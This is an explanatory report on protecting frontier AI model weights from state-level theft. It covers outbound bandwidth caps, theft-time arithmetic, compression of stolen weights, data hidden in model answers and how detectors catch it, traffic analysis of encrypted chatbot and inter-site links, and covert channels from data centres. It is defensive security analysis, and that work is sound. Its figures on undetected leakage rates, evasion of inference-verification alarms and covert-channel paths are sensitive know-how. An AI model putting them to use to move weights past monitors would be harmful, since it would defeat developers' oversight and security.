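Unlike most defences against theft, an outbound cap works even if nobody notices the intruder and the software has flaws the intruder can exploit. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes and an answer takes up a few kilobytes, so an operator can install a line that is fast enough for answers but much too slow for weights. Even an intruder who controls every server behind the line can't send data out faster than the line allows. Thiergart and colleagues rely on the cap for cases where monitoring and every other control have failed.

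*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out an early detailed version of the argument. Its author, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that a limit could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance that limiting and compressing the output would be useful even without a guarantee.

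### How long a theft takes

The time a theft takes depends on three numbers:

T = 8S / (fR)

T is the time in seconds, S is the size of the stolen file in bytes, and R is the cap in bits per second. The 8 converts bytes to bits, and f is the share of the line that the thief can use without anyone noticing.

Suppose the model takes up one terabyte and the thief can use the whole line, so f = 1. Over a line of 1 gigabit per second, the theft takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Over a line of 0.8 megabits per second, it takes 116 days. To make it take five years, the operator must cap the line at about 51 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem in the late 1990s.

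The limit has to be a physical property of the line, because an intruder could change a software setting. Redwood Research suggests a cable that cannot carry more than the permitted rate, with several independent meters on it, some using unusual hardware in case someone has tampered with the usual kind. The meters have to count everything that leaves, including error messages, administrators' sessions and the acknowledgements that ordinary network software sends for incoming data.

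### The bandwidth that users need

The model's answers to users travel over the same line. A model chooses each token from a fixed list, and 16 bits are enough to identify one entry in a list of 65,536. Sending 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 people therefore takes 1,000 × 50 × 16 = 800,000 bits per second, the full capacity of the 0.8-megabit line. A thief with that capacity could steal the model in 116 days. The five-year cap would allow the model to serve only about 64 people at once.

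| Cap | People served at once | Theft using the whole line | Theft using 1% of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 1,250,000 | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| 0.8 megabits per second | 1,000 | 116 days | 32 years |
| 51 kilobits per second | 64 | 5 years | 500 years |

The much better figures in the last column hold only if someone would catch a thief who took more than 1%. The hardware sets R, but f depends on monitoring, which the cap was supposed to make unnecessary. An operator who wants a guarantee has to assume f = 1 and choose between few users and a short delay.

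A popular public service cannot make that choice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a model like GPT-4 has 100 million daily users, who each receive about ten pages of text, or 240,000 bits, a day. That adds up to three terabytes a day. A cap that let all of it through would delay a thief with full use of the line by about eight hours.

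Redwood Research expected a lower ratio of output to weights for a company's most capable model. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. If they expected it to generate vastly more tokens than that, they would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. In the comments on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a reply defending the proposal calls it "reasonably likely" that total output would be comparable in size to the weights. But the traffic that Brown and colleagues assume would, over a year, total about a thousand times the size of the one-terabyte model. The rule of thumb may still hold for a model used only by a laboratory's own researchers, which is the case the SL5 draft is written for.

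### Sending less out

An operator can serve more people under the same cap by sending out less data for each of them. The SL5 draft's methods include removing the model's reasoning and sending out only summaries. If a model writes nine tokens of reasoning for every token of its final answer, removing the reasoning cuts the traffic by 90%. Redwood Research adds that when a model writes several candidate answers and picks the best, the others can stay inside the data centre.

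The operator can also compress the text. Machines on both sides of the cap can hold the same weaker model, one whose theft the developer could tolerate. This model predicts each next token, and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token that the model gave a probability of one half takes one bit to send, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Most tokens are fairly predictable, so the average is low. Redwood Research thought that 0.1 bits per token might be possible, though the author was "radically uncertain".

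Measured savings are smaller but still large. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly and then compressed the rewrites in this way. The compressed rewrites were about 3% of the original size, with no loss of quality on a coding test and a mathematics test. If the original was plain text at about 32 bits per token, that is roughly one bit per token. The 1,000 users would then need about 50 kilobits per second, just within the five-year cap.

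Rinberg and colleagues also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions, and a large model answers each question with one bit. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had first got wrong and a larger model had got right. But much of the gain came from the small model revising its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of these problems with the large model's answers and 19% with its own. On AIME, a set of harder competition problems, it solved 7% with the large model's answers and 11% with its own. Ten bits are therefore a poor substitute for the full answer on difficult research, which is the main work of an SL5 site.

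Compressing answers slows theft in the worst case, in which the thief controls the whole line, but it may not slow a thief who hides a message in the answers. Compression lowers R but also tends to raise f. For example, a hidden message of 0.1 bits per token takes up less than 1% of a 16-bit token and 10% of a one-bit token, but the theft takes equally long in both cases.

### Compressing the stolen copy

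A thief can also compress the weights. Developers who compress a model normally need it to stay fast and accurate, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could take this compression. They split each layer's weights into small groups, sorted similar groups into clusters and replaced each group with the number of its cluster. They compressed the remaining errors in the same way. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the cluster numbers and trained the model further on public data.

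Compression shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenth of its original size. After repair training on a billion tokens, around 0.01% of the amount used to train the original, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so the model's knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

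With fourteenfold compression, the 116-day theft takes just over eight days, and the five-year theft takes a little over four months. The operator would have to lower the cap below 4 kilobits per second to make the theft take five years again.

It is uncertain how well these results carry over to frontier models. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. Their most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion weights, comes from comparing the weights before and after compression, and they did not test whether that model could still answer questions. Developers often run models at a half or a quarter of the original 16 bits per weight. If the one-terabyte file already uses eight bits per weight, compressing it to 1.15 bits per weight makes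 it only about seven times smaller.

The thief also has to run the clustering program on the protected machines. In an SL5 enclave, which blocks unsigned programs, that would require a composition attack. Elsewhere, Brown and colleagues think an intruder could avoid attention by compressing the weights a piece at a time. An operator would be prudent to calculate the cap for a file at most a tenth the size of the actual weights.

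Brown and colleagues also tried to protect the weights by altering them. Extra training made the weights less regular, but only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another method keeps rearranging the weights so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. A thief can convert the pieces back to a standard form, although this was much harder for a whole model than for one layer.

They preferred a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. It survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal. A watermark helps only after the theft, and only if investigators can obtain the stolen weights, which a state service would try to prevent.

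Small models have much less protection from their size. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes and could cross the 0.8-megabit line in less than two days, even uncompressed. Such models need other controls. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers still have to design, eighth.

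### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who hides the weights in answers to the public also has to receive those answers, so the share f is the fraction of traffic that reaches the thief multiplied by the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could run 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of all users, and hide data in up to 10% of each answer, which makes f 0.02%.

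They apply these assumptions to a model with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. If users receive only text, stealing the full file takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days. They also assume defenders have a 0.1% chance of discovering the thief on any day. The thief then has about a 0.25% chance (0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰) of finishing undetected with the full file and an 83% chance with the compressed one. At a similar level of compression, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost about eight points on MMLU, so the thief would get a damaged but still useful copy.

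If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed weights takes less than four days, because an image contains about 50 times as much data as ten pages of text. An operator can avoid this by keeping image and voice generators outside the enclave and letting only text leave it. Brown and colleagues suggest a similar separation.

Re-running answers on a second, trusted machine reduces the amount of data a thief can hide in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports that this limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the answers of a 30-billion-weight model, which makes theft at least 200 times slower. If a site sends out as much data each day as the model contains, theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. Checking takes much less computing than generating the answers, because the second machine can process finished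 text in one pass and needs to examine only a random sample. The calculation assumes that the second machine and the logs are uncompromised, that the thief cannot predict the sample, and that no data leaves by other routes, such as the timing of messages.

That limit shows how much a thief could hide, but it does not give the operator a reliable alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* tested a simple alarm that used the same scoring method and went off at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off falsely on at least 98% of harmless sequences of 250 answers and missed one kind of theft completely.

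The replacement collects weak evidence over many answers. Its score starts at 1, and the alarm goes off if the score reaches 200. The score can rise after an answer that differs suspiciously from the re-run and fall after one that doesn't. If harmless traffic keeps behaving as it did when the operator set up the test, the chance of ever getting a false alarm is at most 1%, however long monitoring continues. An ordinary test repeated every day for years would eventually give a false alarm.

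The new test took a median of 6 to 14 answers to catch thieves who did not know the random numbers used to choose the model's words. Thieves who knew them could hide data only where two words were almost tied, and were harder to catch. One model leaked 0.03 bits per token, about 0.2% of a 16-bit token, through 250 answers without setting off an alarm. At that rate, a thief who collected every answer sent to the 1,000 users in the example would need about 167 years to steal the one-terabyte model, or 12 years with fourteenfold compression.

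These numbers are encouraging for a site with few users, although the largest model tested had only 32 billion weights. Small secrets are still exposed, because at 0.03 bits per token a 256-bit encryption key fits into about 8,500 tokens, which the 1,000 users would receive in less than a second.

### Several leaks and a long wait

When several enclaves hold the same model, their caps add up. If ten enclaves each have a 0.8-megabit-per-second line, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in under 12 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* describes an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. An operator therefore needs one limit for each model, divided among all the places that hold it.

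A leak can also be spread over many conversations, and the time it takes then depends on the number of sessions. A reader of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* estimated that leaking a 0.64-terabyte model at 128 bytes per session would take more than 40 years with 10 million sessions a month, but about five months with a billion.

In the SL5 design, data that leaves an enclave reaches the research network, which has no outside connection. A thief can collect pieces of the weights there but still has to get them out of the building. A single hidden drive could carry them out, however slowly they had arrived, so the rules on drives have to cover the whole research network as well as the enclaves.

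To stop a thief who can wait years, the cap has to make the theft take longer than the weights remain in the enclave, including in old checkpoints and backups. If the theft needs five years and the developer erases the model after 18 months, the thief has 30% of it. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one. Replacing the model with a slightly retrained version may not be enough, because the thief could still combine the barely changed weights with the pieces already stolen.

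A model's commercial value is also an unreliable guide to how long the cap should make a theft take. After two years, a model may be worth little to a rival company but still be able to help with a cyberattack. A developer that worries about misuse therefore needs to set a lower cap or erase old models sooner than one that worries only about competition.

### What passes under any cap

A page of text contains about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and could be sent out under the five-year cap in half a second. Many of the ideas behind frontier models would fit on a page. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, covers how to protect "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model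 performance about every eight months. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Stolen ideas are harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs computing power, data and skilled engineers to turn ideas into a model. But the thief can also apply the ideas to every later model.

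Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartments, which limit how many people know each idea and how many machines store it. At their second security level, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third level adds formal lists of who may enter each compartment, and the fourth adds separate encryption. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They admit this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

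Thiergart rejected strict compartments for much the same reason. Without them, an intelligence service that recruited one well-connected researcher could learn a great deal without sending anything through the capped connection. The workshop's experts considered intelligence gathered from people, including through careless remarks at conferences and social events, the most serious threat to the secrecy of ideas.

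A cap also lets through enough answers to train a copy of the model by distillation. At 16 bits per token, the 0.8-megabit line carries 4.3 billion tokens a day, and the five-year cap allows about 275 million a day. Even at the lower rate, a rival with full access to the answers could gather a billion tokens in under four days. The Chinese firms that US agencies accused of distillation had collected billions. Compressing the answers would let more through. Brown and colleagues note that copies made this way are usually much weaker than the original, which is one reason a thief might still want the weights.

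Thiergart and colleagues protect a model's answers partly because a rival could use them to train a copy. An SL5 research network has no customers, so a rival would first have to break in or recruit someone with access to get the answers. Removing the model's reasoning probably helps too, since that reasoning would be useful for training the copy.

An intruder may not need to copy the weights. Redwood Research points out that someone who has broken into the data centre could use the model there without supervision. A cap on outgoing data would not stop this, because a plan for a cyberattack is as short as any other answer. Preventing such use requires controlling who can send requests to the model and recording every answer it gives.

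## Whether encrypted links between sites can be kept

The outbound cap limits what leaves a weight enclave, but the SL5 draft lets the surrounding research network run between cities over encrypted lines. The operator has to assume that an intelligence service copies everything these lines carry.

### Offices and training runs

An office link lets a researcher in San Francisco use a model hundreds of kilometres away. She sends and receives mostly text. The 1,000 people in the earlier example together needed 0.8 megabits per second, less than many single video calls use.

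Training across several sites needs far more capacity. In ordinary training, each group of accelerators computes corrections to the weights from its own share of the data. The groups then average their corrections and apply the result to every copy of the model before starting the next step a few seconds later. If a model has one trillion weights and each correction takes two bytes, a site has to send about two terabytes per step. At one step every ten seconds, that is 1.6 terabits per second, or two million times the office traffic.

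Someone who decrypted the office link could read code, research ideas and the model's answers. Someone who had the starting weights and decrypted the training link's traffic from the first training step onward could repeat every update and end up with the model.

A training link would also defeat the outbound cap, because a line that carries two terabytes every ten seconds could send out the weights at the same rate. The draft therefore keeps each enclave in one building and moves large amounts of data by hand. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any long-distance connection can be secured against a state, even with several validated encryptors in series.

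### What a listener gets from encrypted traffic

Two machines exchanging secret data usually use a public-key method to agree on a secret key over an open line. They then encrypt the data with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key at both ends. A recording of the line contains both stages. Known quantum attacks do not seriously threaten strong symmetric ciphers, but a large quantum computer could work out the secret key from the recorded public-key exchange and then decrypt the recorded data.

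An attacker could afford to keep the recordings. A line carrying 10 gigabits per second produces about 39 petabytes in a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, the drives would cost roughly $800,000, less than 0.1% of the $1 billion budget that the SL5 draft gives the attacker. A year of the office traffic would fit on a single drive.

A listener can use the timing and volume of the traffic immediately. A training run across two sites would produce a burst of data at every step. The listener could estimate the number of weights in the model from the size of the bursts, and the length of each step from their spacing. If the bursts stopped for an hour and then resumed, the listener could guess that a machine had failed and the operator had restarted from a checkpoint. If they stopped for good, the model would probably be finished. That would be a good time for a thief to activate access that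 had been dormant for years.

### Topics inferred from encrypted chatbot answers

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured what a listener can learn from a chatbot's encrypted answers. Most chatbots send an answer while the model is still writing it, often one token per message. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides the text but adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer token produces a longer message.

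The two Microsoft researchers chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They recorded the size of each encrypted message and the gap before the next one. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations and tested them on wordings that were not in the training data.

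Each classifier's score combines how many target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are correct. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models and 71% for the most resistant one, from Amazon. Sizes were usually much more informative than timing, and more training data improved the results.

McDonald and Bar Or's most striking figure is less certain. They projected that if one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic, a listener could find at least a fifth of these conversations on 17 of the models without any false alarms. But even if a test produces no false alarms among 11,716 unrelated questions, the true false-alarm rate could still be two or three in 10,000, and false alarms would then outnumber correct ones. Both researchers advise reading the projection conservatively.

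Three countermeasures to the attack were also tested: adding random text to each message, sending five tokens at a time and inserting dummy messages. For GPT-4o mini, each lowered the attack's score by less than five percentage points from about 98%. Sending tokens in groups worked much better for most of the other models tested. OpenAI and Microsoft have since started adding random text.

Other researchers have recovered more than the topic. McDonald and Bar Or report that Weiss and colleagues had earlier inferred the length of each token and used a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from the lengths. Carlini and Nasr used the small differences in speed that arise because some systems generate predictable tokens faster.

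An office link with an inline encryptor is a harder target, because the encryptor merges all the staff's traffic into one stream. *Whisper Leak* did not test that case. But when only one researcher is working late at night, the stream may look much like the conversations in the experiment. The office can remove most of this signal by waiting for each answer to finish and sending it in fixed-size blocks.

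### Evidence that states intercept such lines

In October 2013, the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been copying traffic from private fibre lines between the data centres of Google and of Yahoo. According to one document, the NSA had collected more than 180 million records from these lines in 30 days. The companies encrypted many of their users' connections but had left traffic between their own data centres unencrypted. Google was already working to encrypt those lines and sped up the work. The case is strong evidence that leasing a private line does not stop a state from tapping it. Because the traffic was unencrypted, the case provides little evidence about whether good encryption would have protected it.

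The largest recent case is Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), by the NSA, CISA and FBI and co-signed by agencies from twelve other countries, covers activity that partly overlaps with the group's. The hackers it describes had been active since at least 2021 and focused on the large routers at the core of telecom networks and on those that connect carriers to their customers.

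The hackers got in through flaws that manufacturers had made public, one of them in 2018, and the agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. Once inside a router, the hackers added their own addresses to its list of permitted addresses and opened remote logins on unusual ports. In some cases they turned on traffic mirroring, a standard function that sends a copy of passing data somewhere else. They also used private connections between carriers and customers to enter further networks. A laboratory's encrypted line might run through such a router, and the line's operator would have no way to inspect the router.

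Counts of the victims differ because they cover different things. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports at least nine major US telecom and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026) reports hundreds of companies. Gallagher also reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks, and that CISA withheld the study from the public for four years.

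It is unclear whether the carriers have fully removed the intruders. AT&T declared its network clear in December 2024, according to Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024), but outsiders cannot verify the claim. The same year, T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues spent months searching for suspicious activity, then ended an intrusion by cutting the cable of a compromised system.

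A US House investigation published in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network links in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that one of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. In *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen (2026) quotes Chinese experts who said the accusations had no factual basis. A network's position on a route is weak evidence that its owner took part, since carriers routinely pass on other networks' traffic, but it does show another place where someone could eavesdrop.

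The stolen data may stay in use for a long time. FBI cyber official Michael Machtinger said the group was probably keeping it "in perpetuity", according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). He said the FBI did not know exactly what China intended to do with much of it.

### Two encryptors in series

Thiergart and colleagues require at least two inline encryptors from different manufacturers at each end of every line between facilities. The inner one encrypts everything that leaves the site, and the outer one encrypts the result with a different key. The receiving site removes the two layers in reverse order. A listener who finds a flaw in one manufacturer's product still has to break the other layer.

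Using layers of encryption has official precedent. NSA's *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package* (2018) describes how to use multiple encrypted tunnels to protect classified data crossing an untrusted network. Relying on one supplier is also risky. In December 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that unauthorised code in its firewall software could let an attacker decrypt the connections the firewalls protected.

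Two brands of encryptor are less independent than they look if both use the same chip or software library, or if one administrator manages both. The outer encryptor handles only encrypted data, so an attacker who controls it alone learns little beyond timing and volume. The inner one handles the original data, and an attacker who controls it can hide a key in tiny delays between packets, which the outer encryptor will pass on to anyone watching the line. Sadeghi, Schulz and Varadharajan found that existing designs for encrypted tunnels neglected both traffic analysis and such covert channels.

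The draft also requires encryptors validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. At that level, a device has to erase its secret keys if someone opens its cover. But a certificate applies to one version, so an operator who installs an urgent fix may have to run an uncertified version for a while. Validation also does not cover what the traffic pattern reveals. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether Level 3 is enough against the attacker they describe. Government contractors can obtain equipment that the NSA certifies to a higher standard.

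A good encryptor stops all traffic when it fails, rather than send data unprotected. With two encryptors at each end, the link goes down if any of the four fails. If each works 99.9% of the time, the link will be down for about 35 hours a year. The draft leaves open how to add spares safely. Staff waiting for a replacement must not be able to bypass an encryptor to get back to work.

### Guarding the cable and hiding the traffic

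The draft requires a hardened, alarmed conduit for any traffic from a weight enclave that leaves a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. This is practical between neighbouring buildings, but nobody can guard a conduit from a remote data centre to San Francisco in the same way. The draft's overview therefore describes the conduit as a measure for nearby connections, but the rule itself has no distance limit. An architect would need to know whether a model's answer still counts as enclave traffic after it enters the research network, because the office link would be impossible if it does.

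Constant-rate padding hides the timing and volume of traffic. *IP Traffic Flow Security* (Hopps, 2020) describes an encrypted tunnel that sends fixed-size packets at a steady rate. It packs real data into them when there is any and fills the rest with padding, so the line looks equally busy at all times. A system called ditto, from ETH Zürich and the Swiss defence research agency armasuisse, does something similar inside network equipment, using a repeating pattern of packet sizes. APNIC's *ditto prevents traffic-analysis attacks in WANs* (2022) explains that methods designed for ordinary internet traffic add too much overhead for links between large sites.

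An operator could pad the office link to a constant 10 megabits per second, over ten times what the 1,000 users need, and still use very little of a leased fibre's capacity. A training link would have to run all day at the speed of its largest bursts. On either link, the rate must not change when the work does, because doubling it on the first day of a new project would show a listener when the project began.

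Even a link that sends packets at a constant rate may leak information about its traffic, because equipment does slightly different work for real packets and dummy ones. A 2019 mailing-list post, *Inferring and hijacking VPN-tunneled TCP connections*, recounts that researchers separated web from media traffic on such a link, often more easily than on a normal one. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible, and a buyer could test for it by precisely measuring the gaps between packets.

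Padding also keeps the operator from spotting an unusually large transfer on the line, because the line is always full. The operator therefore needs to count the real data before it reaches the encryptors. The outer encryptor is the better place to add the padding, because it can then also smooth out any delays that a compromised inner encryptor introduces.

### Keys that survive a quantum computer

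Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable public-key step with mathematics that no known quantum method can break. NIST published its first standard for it in August 2024. Post-quantum key exchange does not protect traffic recorded before it was adopted, or traffic whose key an employee sells. The methods are fairly new. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering, in about an hour on a single processor core. Designers therefore often combine a new method with an old one, so that an attacker has to break both.

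A site that already uses couriers can avoid the public-key step by having them carry secret keys between the sites. A recording of the line then contains no key exchange to attack. One new 256-bit key per day for ten years takes up less than 120 kilobytes. For text, the sites could use a one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message. No computer can break this encryption if nobody else copies the key and the sites never reuse any part of it. At 0.8 megabits per second, a 16-terabyte drive of random data would last about five years. Both sites would have to guard their copies and erase each part after use.

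An office link seems defensible against a listener on the fibre if its keys are carried by hand and its traffic runs at a constant rate. The remaining danger is mostly at the two ends, where an implant in a terminal or an inner encryptor could read everything unencrypted. These measures don't make a training link as safe, because it would still need a connection between enclaves fast enough to carry the weights.

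### Training by courier

A checkpoint can be several times larger than the final weights because it includes the running averages that the training method uses. If a courier takes six hours to deliver a 16-terabyte checkpoint, the average rate is 5.9 gigabits per second, but the data all arrives at the end. In that time, an ordinary training run with ten-second steps would have synchronised 2,160 times.

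Researchers have found ways to synchronise much less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave several groups of machines the same starting model. Each group trained its own copy for 500 steps on its own data and then calculated how much its weights had changed. The groups averaged these changes, applied the average to the shared model and repeated the process. With eight groups, this worked as well as ordinary training and needed 500 times less communication. When the groups exchanged changes every 1,000 steps, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 2.9% higher than with an exchange every 50 steps.

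Those models had at most 400 million weights. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-weight model on machines on three continents. Every 100 steps, the groups exchanged their changes, compressed to one byte per weight. In 2025, Charles, Teston and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models of up to 10 billion weights and found that its results improved relative to ordinary training as the models grew.

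A daily exchange goes well beyond these experiments, since a day contains 8,640 steps at ten seconds per step, more than 17 times DiLoCo's usual interval. The longer the copies train separately, the more they differ, and the average of two very different models can be worse than either. The size of the delivery is not the obstacle, because the changes to a one-trillion-weight model take up one terabyte at one byte per weight.

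If two sites stop work while the drives are in transit, each also loses six hours of computing a day, so together they do the work of one and a half sites. That might still be worthwhile. If they keep working, each has to merge changes that are already thousands of steps old.

Thiergart and colleagues offer daily exchange by physical media only as a speculative example for reinforcement learning, which is probably the best case for it. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into having the model attempt tasks, and a site can do that alone once it has a copy of the weights. One site could update the model and send out new weights each day, while the others sent back their attempts as text. Even the 0.8-megabit line could carry billions of tokens of attempts a day.

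The attempts would come from a model up to a day old, or older once travel time is included. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a 32-billion-weight model this way over the internet, reports that learning held up in tests with attempts from weights up to four updates old. A fast training run could make many more than four updates in a day. Daily exchange is therefore plausible when tasks take so long that the model is updated only a few times a day. These experiments give little reason to expect daily exchange to work for the initial training of a frontier model.

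Every delivery also sends a copy of the weights by road. The drive is encrypted and its key can travel separately, but a thief could keep the drive until they get the key. With one trip in each direction every day and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a drive on any trip, the chance of losing at least one drive in a year is about 7%.

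## Whether signals leaking from the building matter

Accelerators work on decrypted weights, and like all electronics they give off radio waves and sound. The current they draw also changes with the calculations they perform. Engineers call these signals emanations when they reveal data by accident. A covert channel leaks data deliberately and needs a source inside, such as a hidden transmitter or a malicious program that makes ordinary parts send a signal. An operator can measure emanations before the weights arrive, but may miss a covert channel that stays silent until someone activates it.

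### Accidental emanations

The US military learned about emanations during the Second World War. According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history named after the agency's code word for the problem, a researcher at Bell Laboratories noticed that an encryption machine produced a small spike on an instrument across the laboratory each time it advanced a step. He could read the original message from the spikes. The army's Signal Corps doubted this would work in the field, so Bell's engineers moved into a building about 24 metres from one of its code centres in New York. They recorded signals for an hour and, three or four hours later, had recovered about 75% of the text.

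Every cipher machine that NSA later tested leaked in some way. Some signals travelled half a mile or more through the air, and others a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes.

Those machines handled one character at a time, whereas an accelerator does thousands of calculations at once, and their signals overlap. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information still leaks. With a probe directly over the chip of a small NVIDIA computer, the researchers could identify a weight of a tiny two-layer network after little more than 10,000 recordings. They then placed an antenna one metre from a gaming graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model with one billion weights. With two million recordings, they could detect a link between the signal and individual weights.

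The distant test was much easier than a real theft. Horvath and colleagues assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find only the eighth. They calculate that without those seven weights, each weight could take up to 2⁴⁴ guesses, or about 18 trillion, and the attacker would also have to know the model's inputs. They write that the distant attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would prevent it.

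A model's architecture leaks more easily, but it is of limited use without the weights. Xiao, Feng and colleagues built ModelSpy, which works out the architecture from a graphics processor's radio emissions. Nanowerk's *Single antenna can steal AI model blueprints through walls* (2026) gives its range as up to six metres, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that it identifies the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy.

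Large data centres already have some protection. Jaikaran and Benson (2026), in *Background on TEMPEST*, a US Congressional Research Service memo, note that the public cannot get close to the machines and that many computers working at once mask each other's signals. Masking may be weaker during training, when thousands of accelerators begin and end each step together. Jaikaran and Benson add that nobody has shown publicly how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real spying, and that ordinary hacking usually gets attackers what they want. But listening from a distance leaves nothing on the target's machines for the security team to find, which would appeal to a patient intelligence service.

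### Covert channels

A covert channel can carry far more data, because the attacker can choose a strong signal that is easy to pick out. The broadest public survey is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (May 2026), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The paper is intended to help inspectors enforce a future international agreement on AI. In that setting, the data centre's owner is the suspected cheat, and the inspectors must ensure that no data bypasses the cables they monitor. The physics is the same for a thief who has smuggled hardware or software into somebody else's data centre.

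| Path | Rate in experiments, unless marked as an estimate | Needed inside | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 300 kilobits per second beside the machine; 100 through 15 cm of concrete | Software | Metal enclosure, jamming |
| Sound in air | 800 kilobits per second at 0.7 m; 180 at 6 m | Hidden ultrasonic device | Metal panels, ducts with bends |
| Vibration in solids | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Hidden ultrasonic device | Air between racks, damped mounts |
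| Sound in cooling water | 4 megabits per second through layers of steel and water | Hidden ultrasonic device | A break where the water falls through air |
| Voltage in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimate) | Hidden electronics | Electrical grounding of the water |
| Power lines | 1 kilobit per second with software; several megabits with hardware (estimate) | Software or hidden electronics | Filters, added noise |
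| Hidden optical fibre | Megabits per second if the fibre only senses vibration (estimate); far more if it carries light | Hidden cable | Searches, control of every fibre at the boundary |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bits per second at 1.5 m, through a metal cage | Software | None in MIRI's design, because the rate is so low |

Most of these distances are short. At 17 megabits per second, the one-terabyte model from the earlier examples would leak in about five days, but the transmitter and receiver would have to be attached to opposite sides of the same piece of steel. Radio through concrete would take about two and a half years, and software that signals over the power line would take about 250 years. A thief who wants a frontier model's weights therefore probably needs hidden hardware in the building and a receiver close by. Placing them is difficult if the operator guards the surrounding rooms,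 and much easier in a hall shared with other tenants. Power lines and water pipes need more care because they can carry a signal beyond the guarded area.

### The Shannon–Hartley limit

Defenders do not have to silence a channel completely. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry data reliably through random noise:

C = B · log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the capacity in bits per second. B is the bandwidth in hertz, the width of the frequency range the signal uses. SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the signal power divided by the noise power, both at the receiver.

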